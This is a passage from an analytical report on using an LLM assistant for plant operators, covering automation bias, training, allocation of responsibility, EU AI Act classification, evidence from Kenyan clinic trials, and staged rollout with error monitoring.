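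Accuracy ratings can help professionals. In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, the ratings raised physicians' scores. They help only if they are lower for wrong answers, so the plant has to test whether they are. Naming the doubtful item is safer for an operator, who would know what to check after reading "Valve reading is 40 seconds old" but not after reading "82% confident".

### Warnings that teach people to ignore good advice

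Warnings are more useful when they appear only on replies that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies and 20 are wrong. If every reply carries a warning, 980 of the warnings accompany right answers, and operators will soon stop reading them. If a software check instead flags only 50 replies, including 16 of the wrong ones, about one warning in three is justified, so the warnings deserve attention. However, the other four wrong replies carry no warning, and operators may trust them more as a result.

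Warnings can also cause under-reliance. In the experiment with medical questions, participants' accuracy on questions the tool had answered correctly fell from 95% to 83% with the impersonal expression of doubt. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. An operator who has learned to distrust the assistant may dismiss a correct reply that the valve is open.

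Withholding doubtful answers has a similar side effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that it reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions but led people to miss more problems (false negatives). People may take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. When the assistant withholds an answer about the valve, the message should therefore read "Valve position unknown: check before starting" rather than just "No answer available".

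### What air traffic controllers know about their tools

Air traffic controllers in the UK work safely with software that often gives false warnings. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two operations rooms and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers. The controllers use tools that predict when two aircraft will come too close. One recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were false, and that the skill lay in "weeding out" those conflicts. Another trusted a tool about 90% of the time but took care in situations where it had misled them before.

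Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfect if its users know where it is weak. Controllers learn this from daily use and from each other, and crews differ in how they handle the same tool. The researchers did not measure how often controllers judged a warning correctly, so the study is better evidence of how controllers learn a tool's weaknesses than of how accurate their knowledge is.

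This knowledge is harder to gain with an LLM. A controller who doubts a predicted conflict can watch the two aircraft on radar and soon see whether the prediction was right. An operator who starts a pump because of a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, because the valve happened to be shut that time and nothing went wrong. An LLM's errors are also less regular. In the cockpit tests, GPT-5.6 Sol handled one engine fire every time and a similar one almost never, and it left out steps it had carried out in other runs.

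Suppose an operator asks about start conditions 20 times a year, and 5% of the replies are wrong. The operator can expect one wrong reply a year and has a 36% chance of seeing none. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the operator asks only five such questions per version, and the chance of seeing no error before the next change is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Thirty operators would together get seven or eight wrong replies in those three months. A crew that records and shares these errors can therefore build up experience of them, but a single operator hardly can.

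Some weak spots remain when the model is replaced because they come mainly from the documents and the surrounding software. Operators can learn to expect these, which include outdated document revisions, confusion between pumps 2A and 2B, and stale readings. If the assistant leaves out conditions at random, there is no pattern to learn, so the plant has to rely on a check that the operator makes every time.

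### Training

General training in AI gives operators only weak protection against wrong answers. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of it and still scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Buçinca and colleagues note that in clinical research, steps taken at the moment of decision have worked better than teaching people about bias. However, Cusacovich and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from an LLM when they also receive training in AI. These findings are compatible if training helps people use good advice more than it helps them spot bad advice.

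A more specific approach is to have people practice with planted errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their participants a practice round in which, for the smaller mazes, two of the AI's ten suggestions were wrong and people learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. The researchers added the round because people in pilot runs behaved erratically until they knew the tool. They did not compare groups with and without practice, so its effect on over-reliance is unknown.

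In the plant's simulator, an instructor could include a reply that omits the valve condition, let the operator act on it, and then show which line of the controlled copy would have exposed the error. This gives operators feedback within minutes, which they often lack on shift. Errors should appear early and at irregular intervals, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The exercises also need correct answers that look suspicious, or operators will learn to reject everything. Instructors can check whether the training worked by comparing RAIR and RSR before and after it, using kinds of errors the operators haven't practised.

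Operators also need practice without the assistant. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a model for answers may weaken their ability to form and revise a diagnosis. Similarly, deciding before seeing the assistant's answer helps little if an operator can no longer judge the valve independently. In some simulator sessions, operators should therefore find the start conditions in the paper procedure and explain what each one prevents.

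A single page showing a real question, the assistant's wrong reply and the source that exposed the error may be enough to teach operators about known weak spots. Operators who helped set up the assistant should take this training too. *If I Had All the Time in the World* describes research in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate.

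### The pump question with ten minutes and with thirty seconds

Suppose pump 2A has tripped and the operator has ten minutes to decide whether to start pump 2B. In a second case, the equipment heats up much faster, and the operator has 30 seconds to decide. Starting the pump takes another minute in both cases. The times in this example are invented, and a plant would have to measure its own.

| Step | Time needed | Ten minutes | Thirty seconds |
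|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes down a first decision and the conditions they remember | 20 s | Yes | No, but the operator may recall the condition |
| Operator types the question and gets the condition with its source | 30 s | Yes | No |
| Colleague walks to the valve and reports its position | 4 min | Yes | No |
| Operator compares the reply with the controlled paper copy | 90 s | Yes, during the walk | No |
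| Operator answers "What does this reply take for granted?" | 30 s | Yes, during the walk | No |
| Operator looks at the valve position on the panel | 5 s | Yes, during the walk | Yes |
| Operator and supervisor settle any disagreement | 1 min | Yes | No |

An operator with ten minutes has time for the whole protocol, which takes 5 minutes and 50 seconds. If the assistant's reply came from revision 4, checking the paper copy would reveal it. If the valve sensor were faulty, the colleague would notice. Writing down a first decision helps the operator spot omissions, because someone who wrote "valve must be shut" will notice if the reply leaves it out.

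An operator who has only 30 seconds will spend them all typing the question, with no time left to open a source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a source was associated with an extra minute per question, even without an emergency. People under pressure are also less inclined to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people skip independent verification of automated advice more often under mental load.

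When the pump trips, the operator has time to use only what the plant prepared beforehand. Training can make the valve condition familiar enough to recall at once. Fixed software can display the condition from revision 5 and the current valve position as soon as the pump trips, without a language model and without the operator having to ask. The operator can read this and look at the panel in about ten seconds. If the display and the panel disagree, the operator has no time to find out why, so the procedure must already state what to do, such as leaving the pump off and starting the backup cooling.

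For this question, the assistant may therefore "answer with source only" if the operator has ten minutes, but it should refuse and refer the operator to the fixed display if there are only 30 seconds. It should not answer "Should I start the pump?" in either case, because the protocol checks one condition and doesn't repeat the whole decision.

The fast version still can't catch a faulty valve sensor that feeds both the panel and the fixed display. A plant where operators must make such decisions in 30 seconds needs a second sensor, or an interlock that physically prevents the pump from starting while the valve is open.

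## Assigning responsibility for the decision

If no interlock stops the pump, a wrong answer from the assistant can lead to damage, and someone will then ask whose fault it was. A plant should assign responsibility before the assistant goes into use, since people can carry out a duty only if they know it is theirs.

### Authority, accountability, liability and prevention

The word "responsibility" covers several things, and different people often hold them. Authority is the right to decide. At the plant, the operator is allowed to start the standby pump, and the shift supervisor can overrule them. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and accept the consequences, such as retraining or discipline. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make a person or company pay compensation or a penalty. In many legal systems, an employer pays for damage that its employees carelessly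 cause at work, so the operator may be accountable while the company is liable.

The fourth is the ability to prevent the error. When the assistant answers from revision 4, the person best placed to prevent the accident is whoever should have removed that revision from the index weeks earlier. That person has no authority over the pump. A supplier's assurance that the human always decides therefore establishes only who has authority.

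### Rules that put a person in charge

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 gives authority and responsibility to the same person. The pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54, addresses the company that holds the plant's licence. The company may let only licensed operators work the reactor controls, must keep one of them at the controls while the reactor runs, and must name senior operators to direct their work. Staff may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence conditions to protect the public if they can see no adequate permitted action,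 but a senior operator must approve the departure.

An assistant can't take command under either rule, and nobody has to obey it. But neither rule covers advice from a machine. They don't specify how far a pilot or operator may act on a reply without checking it, who must keep the assistant's documents up to date, or who is responsible for a wrong reply that the person could not have recognised as wrong.

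Aviation authorities reviewed three AI tools from SafeTeam, a European research project. *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2025) reports the UK regulator's view of one that supports air traffic controllers. The developers, the air navigation service and the controllers had no formal understanding of how they shared accountability, which the report calls a "liability gap". For now, the controller who makes the decision is liable. But at the time of the review, the tool seemed to show no measure of uncertainty and could not detect when its forecasts were getting worse, so the controller would have been liable for advice whose quality they could not see.

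The report does say that EU air traffic rules would require the employer, the air navigation service, to validate and approve the tool before controllers used it. With a second tool, which maps collision risk for drone flights, the drone operator stays accountable, though the report says that arrangements for sharing the risk may develop. Users of that map could mistake an area without data for one without traffic, and the drone operator can guard against this only if the designers have made the difference visible.

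### Who deserves the blame

One position is that the operator makes the decision and so bears full responsibility for it. This makes it clear who has the final say in an emergency, and it gives the operator a reason to double-check. The operator also usually has the most current information about the plant. But having authority over a decision doesn't give the operator control over the information behind it, and double-checking is impossible without another source. These advantages are reasons to give one person the final say, but they don't clear everyone who supplied that person with bad information of blame.

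In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the lamp on the panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close. The operators thought it was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft in conditions that automation had given them little practice in handling.

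The reply to Elish is that operators also make their own mistakes. An operator who ignores a controlled copy within arm's reach is not taking the blame for someone else's mistake. The idea of a crumple zone gives investigators a reason to check whether blame has been misplaced, but they still have to work out where it belongs.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know what it would do and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour and describe it in a manual, and a user who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Matthias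 concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

Many assistants for operators don't fit this description, because the model stays fixed between updates. Their replies are still hard to predict, so the argument still partly applies. But managers don't need to predict a particular reply to know that replies of that kind are sometimes wrong. If tests have shown that the assistant omits a condition in one reply out of fifty, the managers who let operators use it without a check are responsible for that choice. A gap in responsibility remains when careful testing gave nobody reason to expect that kind of error. Even then, the law can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault, as it often does for dangerous products. The reply based on revision 4 doesn't fall into this gap, because it came from an ordinary failure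 to withdraw a document.

### Knowledge, time and means to check

Each position is right about some accidents, and an investigator can tell which one applies by asking whether the operator had the knowledge, time and means to check the assistant's answer.

Suppose an operator has learned in training that the assistant sometimes cites old revisions, and has ten minutes to check the controlled copy in the control room. If they start the pump without doing so, it is fair to hold them accountable, because they could have caught the error. They would have lacked the time if they had only 30 seconds, the means if the controlled copy was also still revision 4, and the knowledge if their training had told them only to open the cited page, which would have felt like a proper check. Blaming them in any of these three cases would make them a crumple zone, taking the blame for an error they were in no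 position to catch.

The same questions apply to everyone else. The document owner knew that revision 4 was out of date, could have withdrawn it and had weeks to do so. An operator's lapse does not make that failure less serious. Two people can each be fully accountable for one accident, even though their shares of the compensation must add up to the damage.

The test also exposes duties that exist only on paper. Suppose a supplier's contract requires operators to verify every answer. If a crew asks 40 questions in a shift and each check takes 90 seconds, checking takes

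40 × 90 s = 3,600 s,

or one hour per shift. A plant that signs the contract without finding that hour has arranged for somebody to take the blame, but it has not arranged for anyone to check.

### How mock jurors judge professionals who used AI

People who judge an accident afterwards may consider things other than knowledge, time and means. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the US public acted as jurors. The 1,334 participants (a figure from 2 Minute Medicine) considered two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One left AI out, and the others varied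 what the AI had found and what the jurors learned about it.

Jurors were harsher when the AI had spotted what the radiologist missed. In that version, 72.9% found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. The university's account adds that a radiologist in this position could be worse off than one who missed the finding without any AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. This is reasonable, because overriding an alarm looks careless if alarms are nearly always right, but much less so if half of them are false.

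*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment that kept the error the same but varied how the radiologist had worked. Its 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who saw nothing wrong on a scan where AI had flagged a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it in one version, and both before and after in the other. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points.

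In these cases the professional overrode AI that was right. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, including advice that departed from normal practice. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the physician, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar protection, even though the physician still gave standard care.

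All of these findings come from invented medical cases, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that most radiology malpractice suits never go to trial. Still, professionals who expect such judgements have a motive to go along with the assistant, because a log showing that they overrode it when it was right could be used against them. An employer can weaken that motive by judging operators on how they checked, not on whether they agreed with the assistant. Writing down a first decision before reading the reply, as in the ten-minute protocol, leaves much the same evidence of independent thought as the radiologist's first look.

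### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties that directly affect whether an operator can check an AI system's output. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For the pump assistant, the supplier is the provider and the plant is the deployer. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

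Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override a reply, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the plant, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The plant must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it may present a risk. It must also inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system.

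Training gives operators knowledge, and authority and support give them much of what they need to act on it. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but an employer that gives operators no time to decide can hardly claim to have supported them. Both articles place duties on companies, not on the operator personally, which weakens the view that the operator is responsible for everything.

Who pays for damage depends on laws other than the Act. One is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a worker injured because of a defective assistant could claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the contract between plant and supplier matters more for a wrecked pump.

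### Which assistants the Act covers

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and authorities that companies need were not ready.

| Where the assistant works | How it could be high-risk | Start of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | As a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
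| Clinic | As a medical device, or a safety component of one, that requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | As a safety component, under the EU's machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and air traffic control | As a safety component, under aviation law | When aviation rules adopt the requirements |

For machinery and aviation, the EU will add requirements such as human oversight to each sector's own law. It need not carry over the deployer's duties in Article 26, so an airline or a machine owner may have to look elsewhere for its obligations. Systems already in use on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A plant that updates its assistant every few months could lose the exemption if replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

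McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, an assistant at a utility is high-risk only if the government has also designated the company a critical entity. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one power station and not at another.

The hardest question is whether an assistant that only answers questions is a "safety component". Under the July amendment, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deal with products, count wrong outputs as malfunctions but require the danger to be more than theoretical. In the draft's example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently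 is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

The draft examples for infrastructure are more lenient. The European Commission doesn't count AI that answers questions from a technical user guide for network maintenance as high-risk. It also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage, because the warning is one precaution among several and the grid doesn't depend on it. In McCann FitzGerald's summary, however, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. The assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk class when a planner asks about next week's maintenance, but the case for including it is much stronger when an operator asks for the start conditions of a pump that has to run within minutes.

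Leaving the decision to a person does not rule out a high-risk classification, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. An independent safeguard may matter more to the classification. The draft excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work without it. An interlock that keeps the pump from starting against an open valve would prevent the accident and, by the same reasoning, weaken the case for calling the assistant a safety component.

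A plant should record how it classified the system and why. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. The plant should also review the classification when it adds a use. If it starts using a supplier's document search for advice on start-up, and this makes the system high-risk, the plant can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The supplier must then share what it knows about the system's limits and faults, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Whatever the classification, both plant and supplier must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

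### An allocation for the pump

Suppose the plant issued revision 5 three weeks ago. The document owner withdrew revision 4 from the plant's library but left its expiry date blank in the assistant's index, and the software treats a blank as still in force. At 03:04 the assistant cites revision 4. The operator opens the cited page, finds that it permits the start, and starts pump 2B while pump 2A's discharge valve is open. The equipment overheats, but nobody is hurt.

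| Who | Duty | What went wrong | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Block documents without a confirmed validity date, show the revision and its status, report known faults | The software accepted a blank date | Software versions, test results, fault notices |
| Employer | Decide which questions the assistant may answer, test it with superseded documents, provide training and time for checks | Nobody tested it with an old revision, and training stopped at opening the cited page | Approved rulings, acceptance tests, training and staffing records |
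| Document owner | Withdraw the old revision everywhere and confirm that the index has changed | Revision 4 stayed in the index | Issue and withdrawal notices, index log |
| Shift supervisor | Brief the crew on changed procedures, free a colleague to check, suspend the assistant when in doubt | The handover did not mention revision 5 | Handover log |
| Operator | Check start conditions against the controlled copy, decide, record the decision | The operator checked only the page that the assistant had cited | Question, reply, pages opened, commands |

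The operator had ten minutes and a controlled copy in the room, but had never learned that a cited page could be out of date. They should explain what they did and take part in retraining. Disciplining them for following their training would be unfair and would teach the rest of the crew to keep quiet about similar errors. The document owner and the employer bear more responsibility than the operator. The supplier does too, because someone else will eventually leave a date blank and a safe design allows for that. If training had required operators to check the controlled copy, the operator would be accountable for skipping the check, but the other parties would be just as responsible as they are now.

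The supplier may have bought the language model from another company. That company could have done little to prevent this accident, because the model accurately reported the passage it received. For a high-risk system, the supplier needs a written agreement with the model's maker on the information and technical access the supplier requires to meet its own duties.

With five parties, each may assume that another is watching. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers of powerful general-purpose models should avoid this. The code separates the roles of overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also expects the developer to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information. A plant could use a smaller version of the scheme. The operations manager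 would own the risk from the assistant and answer for anything that falls between two duties, such as the blank date. A safety engineer would monitor the risk, someone outside the project would check their work, and the plant's directors would oversee all three.

### Records for reconstructing the event

An investigator can't find out what the operator saw by asking the assistant again. The model may word its reply differently, and someone may have corrected the index by then. The software therefore has to save the exchange as it happened:

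- the question as the operator typed or spoke it, with the active alarms
- the passages retrieved, with the revision and validity date of each
- every reading fetched, with its source and time of measurement
- the versions of the index, the language model and the surrounding software, and the instructions given to the model
- the reply exactly as it appeared, including any warnings and whether the operator had to scroll to see them
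- the sources the operator opened, the checks they recorded and the commands they gave

All the clocks must agree, because a valve reading stamped 03:04:10 is of little use if the control system's clock runs 40 seconds ahead of the assistant's. The log also can't capture checks made outside the systems, such as looking at the panel or asking a colleague. Unless the operator notes these checks, an investigator may wrongly conclude that nobody made any.

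These details can shift the blame for the same wrong reply. If the index listed revision 4 with a blank date, as it did here, the document owner and the supplier have to explain it. If the index had marked revision 4 as expired and the search returned it anyway, the software is at fault. If the screen showed "superseded" in red and the operator went ahead despite having time to check, the operator has the most to explain.

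Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. An error in a rarely used procedure can stay hidden for longer, and a lawsuit may begin years after the damage. The plant should keep the exchanges that led to safety-related actions for as long as it keeps its other operating records. After an accident, it should preserve everything from that time before anyone updates the index or the model.

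## Introducing the assistant in stages and watching it in use

Saved exchanges with the assistant help investigators after an accident, and reviewers can also use them to find wrong answers before anyone acts on them. The plant can start collecting exchanges before operators see any replies, then bring the assistant into the control room in stages, each with a written rule for when to stop.

### Four stages

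| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies logged but not shown | Reviewers find no severe error in several hundred replies to real questions | A reply relies on a superseded revision or leaves out a safety condition |
| Simulator sessions | Crews make fewer severe errors with the assistant than without it, and catch most planted errors | Operators act on a severe planted error that they had time to check |
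| Supervised use on low-consequence questions | A reviewer reads every reply for some months, and the error rate stays below the plant's limit | The assistant answers a question it should refuse, or someone uses a reply for a safety-related action |
| Wider use, adding one crew and one type of question at a time | Sampled replies, near-miss reports and drills stay within the limits | A severe wrong answer reaches an operator, or the error rate passes its limit |

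The plant should set the limits before each stage begins, because a team that has worked on an assistant for a year will be tempted to explain away a bad result. If the plant has to stop a stage, it can withdraw one type of question, find the cause and repeat the previous stage instead of abandoning the assistant. The shift supervisor should be able to suspend the assistant immediately, but someone outside the project should decide when it comes back.

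The first stage is difficult with a conversational assistant because the assistant produces nothing to log until someone asks it a question. The plant can feed it the queries that staff type into the existing document search, or have an engineer sit with the crew and write down what they ask each other. Both sources capture the wording people use at night, though neither exactly matches what operators would ask an assistant. Someone should read the logged replies every day, because one may point to a real hazard that the crew has missed.

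In the third stage, operators might ask what other plants found after similar pump trips. They have days to check the answer before next week's maintenance. Questions about start conditions should wait for the fourth stage. If only half the crews get the assistant at first, the plant can also compare the two groups.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence on staged introduction comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review the notes a clinician enters during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up for serious concerns. The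 clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may leave the decision unchanged.

An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe replies among the 99 it could assess, which suggests that at most about 3% of the tool's replies were unsafe. But clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically in the background.

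At the end of January 2025, a random half of the clinicians at each clinic got the new version. For the others, the software logged its replies without showing them. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the replies often came too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. After Penda fixed this and began coaching clinicians, the share of such visits fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

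*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of the same tool. Six Kenyan family doctors decided whether each treatment had failed, without knowing which patients' clinicians had used the tool. Failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital referral and a missed diagnosis.

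| | 2025 rollout study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 106 clinicians, 39,849 visits | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients |
| Quality of recorded care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74 times) and treatment plan (1.71 times) |
| Patient outcomes | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
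| Median length of visit | 16.4 minutes with the tool, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, the failure rate was slightly higher, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The trial's main result was that patients did not do measurably better, although the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the better decisions.

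One explanation is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Another is that the doctors who graded quality in both studies saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors in the 2025 study also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error.

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the research. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

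The results give little evidence about rare harm. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A single plant will never have that many pump trips, so it can't rely on accident statistics to show that its assistant is safe.

### From the clinic to the control room

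Clinicians and control room operators both make decisions with incomplete information, under time pressure and between interruptions, and follow local rules that differ from general practice. At first, AI Consult prompted clinicians for details of patients' history that Penda does not routinely collect and for tests it does not offer.

The timing of the check also matters in both places. Penda considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and taking it back was uncomfortable. An operator who has already told the crew that pump 2B is about to start may feel the same reluctance when the valve condition appears on the screen.

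A clinic has more chances to learn from its mistakes, though. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, many with similar complaints, so a pattern of bad advice can show up within weeks. Patients can often come back if the first treatment doesn't work, whereas a wrong pump start can wreck equipment in minutes.

The largest difference is that AI Consult doesn't hold a conversation. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and said she would have missed it "on any other day". She credited the tool, which checks her work without waiting for her to suspect a problem. An operator needs this kind of help with the slowly wearing pump. The Kenyan studies are therefore better evidence for a background check on decisions than for an assistant that answers questions. The version that worked on request was closer to such an assistant,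 but nobody compared patients' outcomes with and without it.

### Pilots without published results

According to World Nuclear News, Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the early adopters in the six-month pilot of NIVA, the assistant for US nuclear plants. In the article, a Constellation executive says the company is exploring how AI tools can help employees find and apply expertise. The article doesn't report how many questions staff asked, how many answers were wrong, how often the assistant declined to answer, or what would have stopped the pilot.

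The pilot is therefore evidence that companies were willing to try the assistant and release it, but not of how accurate it is. The suppliers and participating plants may well have unpublished accuracy figures. A plant considering NIVA should ask for error rates by type of question, how the answers were graded, the model version and any reports of answers that misled someone. If the supplier can't provide these, the plant should start from the first stage with its own questions.

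Lufthansa's troubleshooting assistant is at an earlier stage. EASA (2025) reported that Lufthansa Group had presented its investigation of an LLM-based assistant at the agency's AI conference in August 2025. The two work together under an Innovation Partnership Contract, an arrangement for exploring new technology with the regulator. The announcement includes no accuracy figures or statement that EASA approved the tool. The agency has posted slides and recordings of the conference, where readers can look for details of the design.

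Lufthansa Industry Solutions, a Lufthansa subsidiary, says in *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance* that the testing company TÜV SÜD and Calvin Risk evaluated its AI Maintenance Assistant, and that the assistant already meets key requirements of the EU AI Act. The announcement does not identify this product as the assistant examined with EASA. Meeting legal requirements also does not show that the assistant gives mechanics the right answers, so a buyer would still need test results.

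### Sampling answers for review

Once operators use the assistant widely, experts can't read every reply. They can review a random sample, but a small sample often misses a real problem. The calculation for error-free tests also shows how often this happens if 2% of answers are wrong:

| Answers reviewed | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|
| 60 | 30% |
| 150 | 5% |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong answer. If they recognise only four in five, the chance of finding no wrong answers in 150 rises to about 9%. Reviewers need the readings and alarms from the time of the question to tell whether a statement such as "the valve is shut" was true. They should also look up the controlled procedure before they read the reply, for the same reason that operators should.

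A random sample will contain few of the questions that matter most. If operators ask 3,000 questions a month and 100 of them concern start conditions, a sample of 150 would include about five of these. It is better to review all 100 and take the random sample from the rest.

The plant also needs to decide how many errors should stop the assistant. If the true error rate is 2%, reviewers can expect three errors in 150 answers, but they will find seven or more about 3% of the time by chance. A monthly limit of seven would therefore cause a false stop roughly once every two and a half years, which most plants could accept. For answers that omit a safety condition, the limit should be one.

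### Refusals, overrides and near misses

Some warning signs can be spotted without expert review. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that documents have dropped out of the index, and a sudden fall may mean that the assistant has started to guess. Slow replies should trigger a separate alarm, since Penda discovered its delays only by watching clinicians work.

Overrides, where operators go against the assistant's answer, are harder to interpret. An override rate near zero could mean that the answers are excellent or that nobody checks them. Penda mainly measured the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, and sent each clinician their own figure and their rank among colleagues. This got clinicians to pay attention to the alerts, but it also rewarded them for following bad ones.

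Agweyu and colleagues closely examined 1,000 replies that came with red alerts. Experts rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably under-reliance. Counting overrides alone could not have shown this, so a plant should likewise have reviewers judge whether each sampled override was right.

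User ratings are a useful early warning but a poor measure of accuracy, because an operator who has accepted a wrong answer will not give it a thumbs down. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians rated only 12.5% of about 155,000 replies and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs up. The share of thumbs down was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the model's instructions, and between 4% and 7% afterwards.

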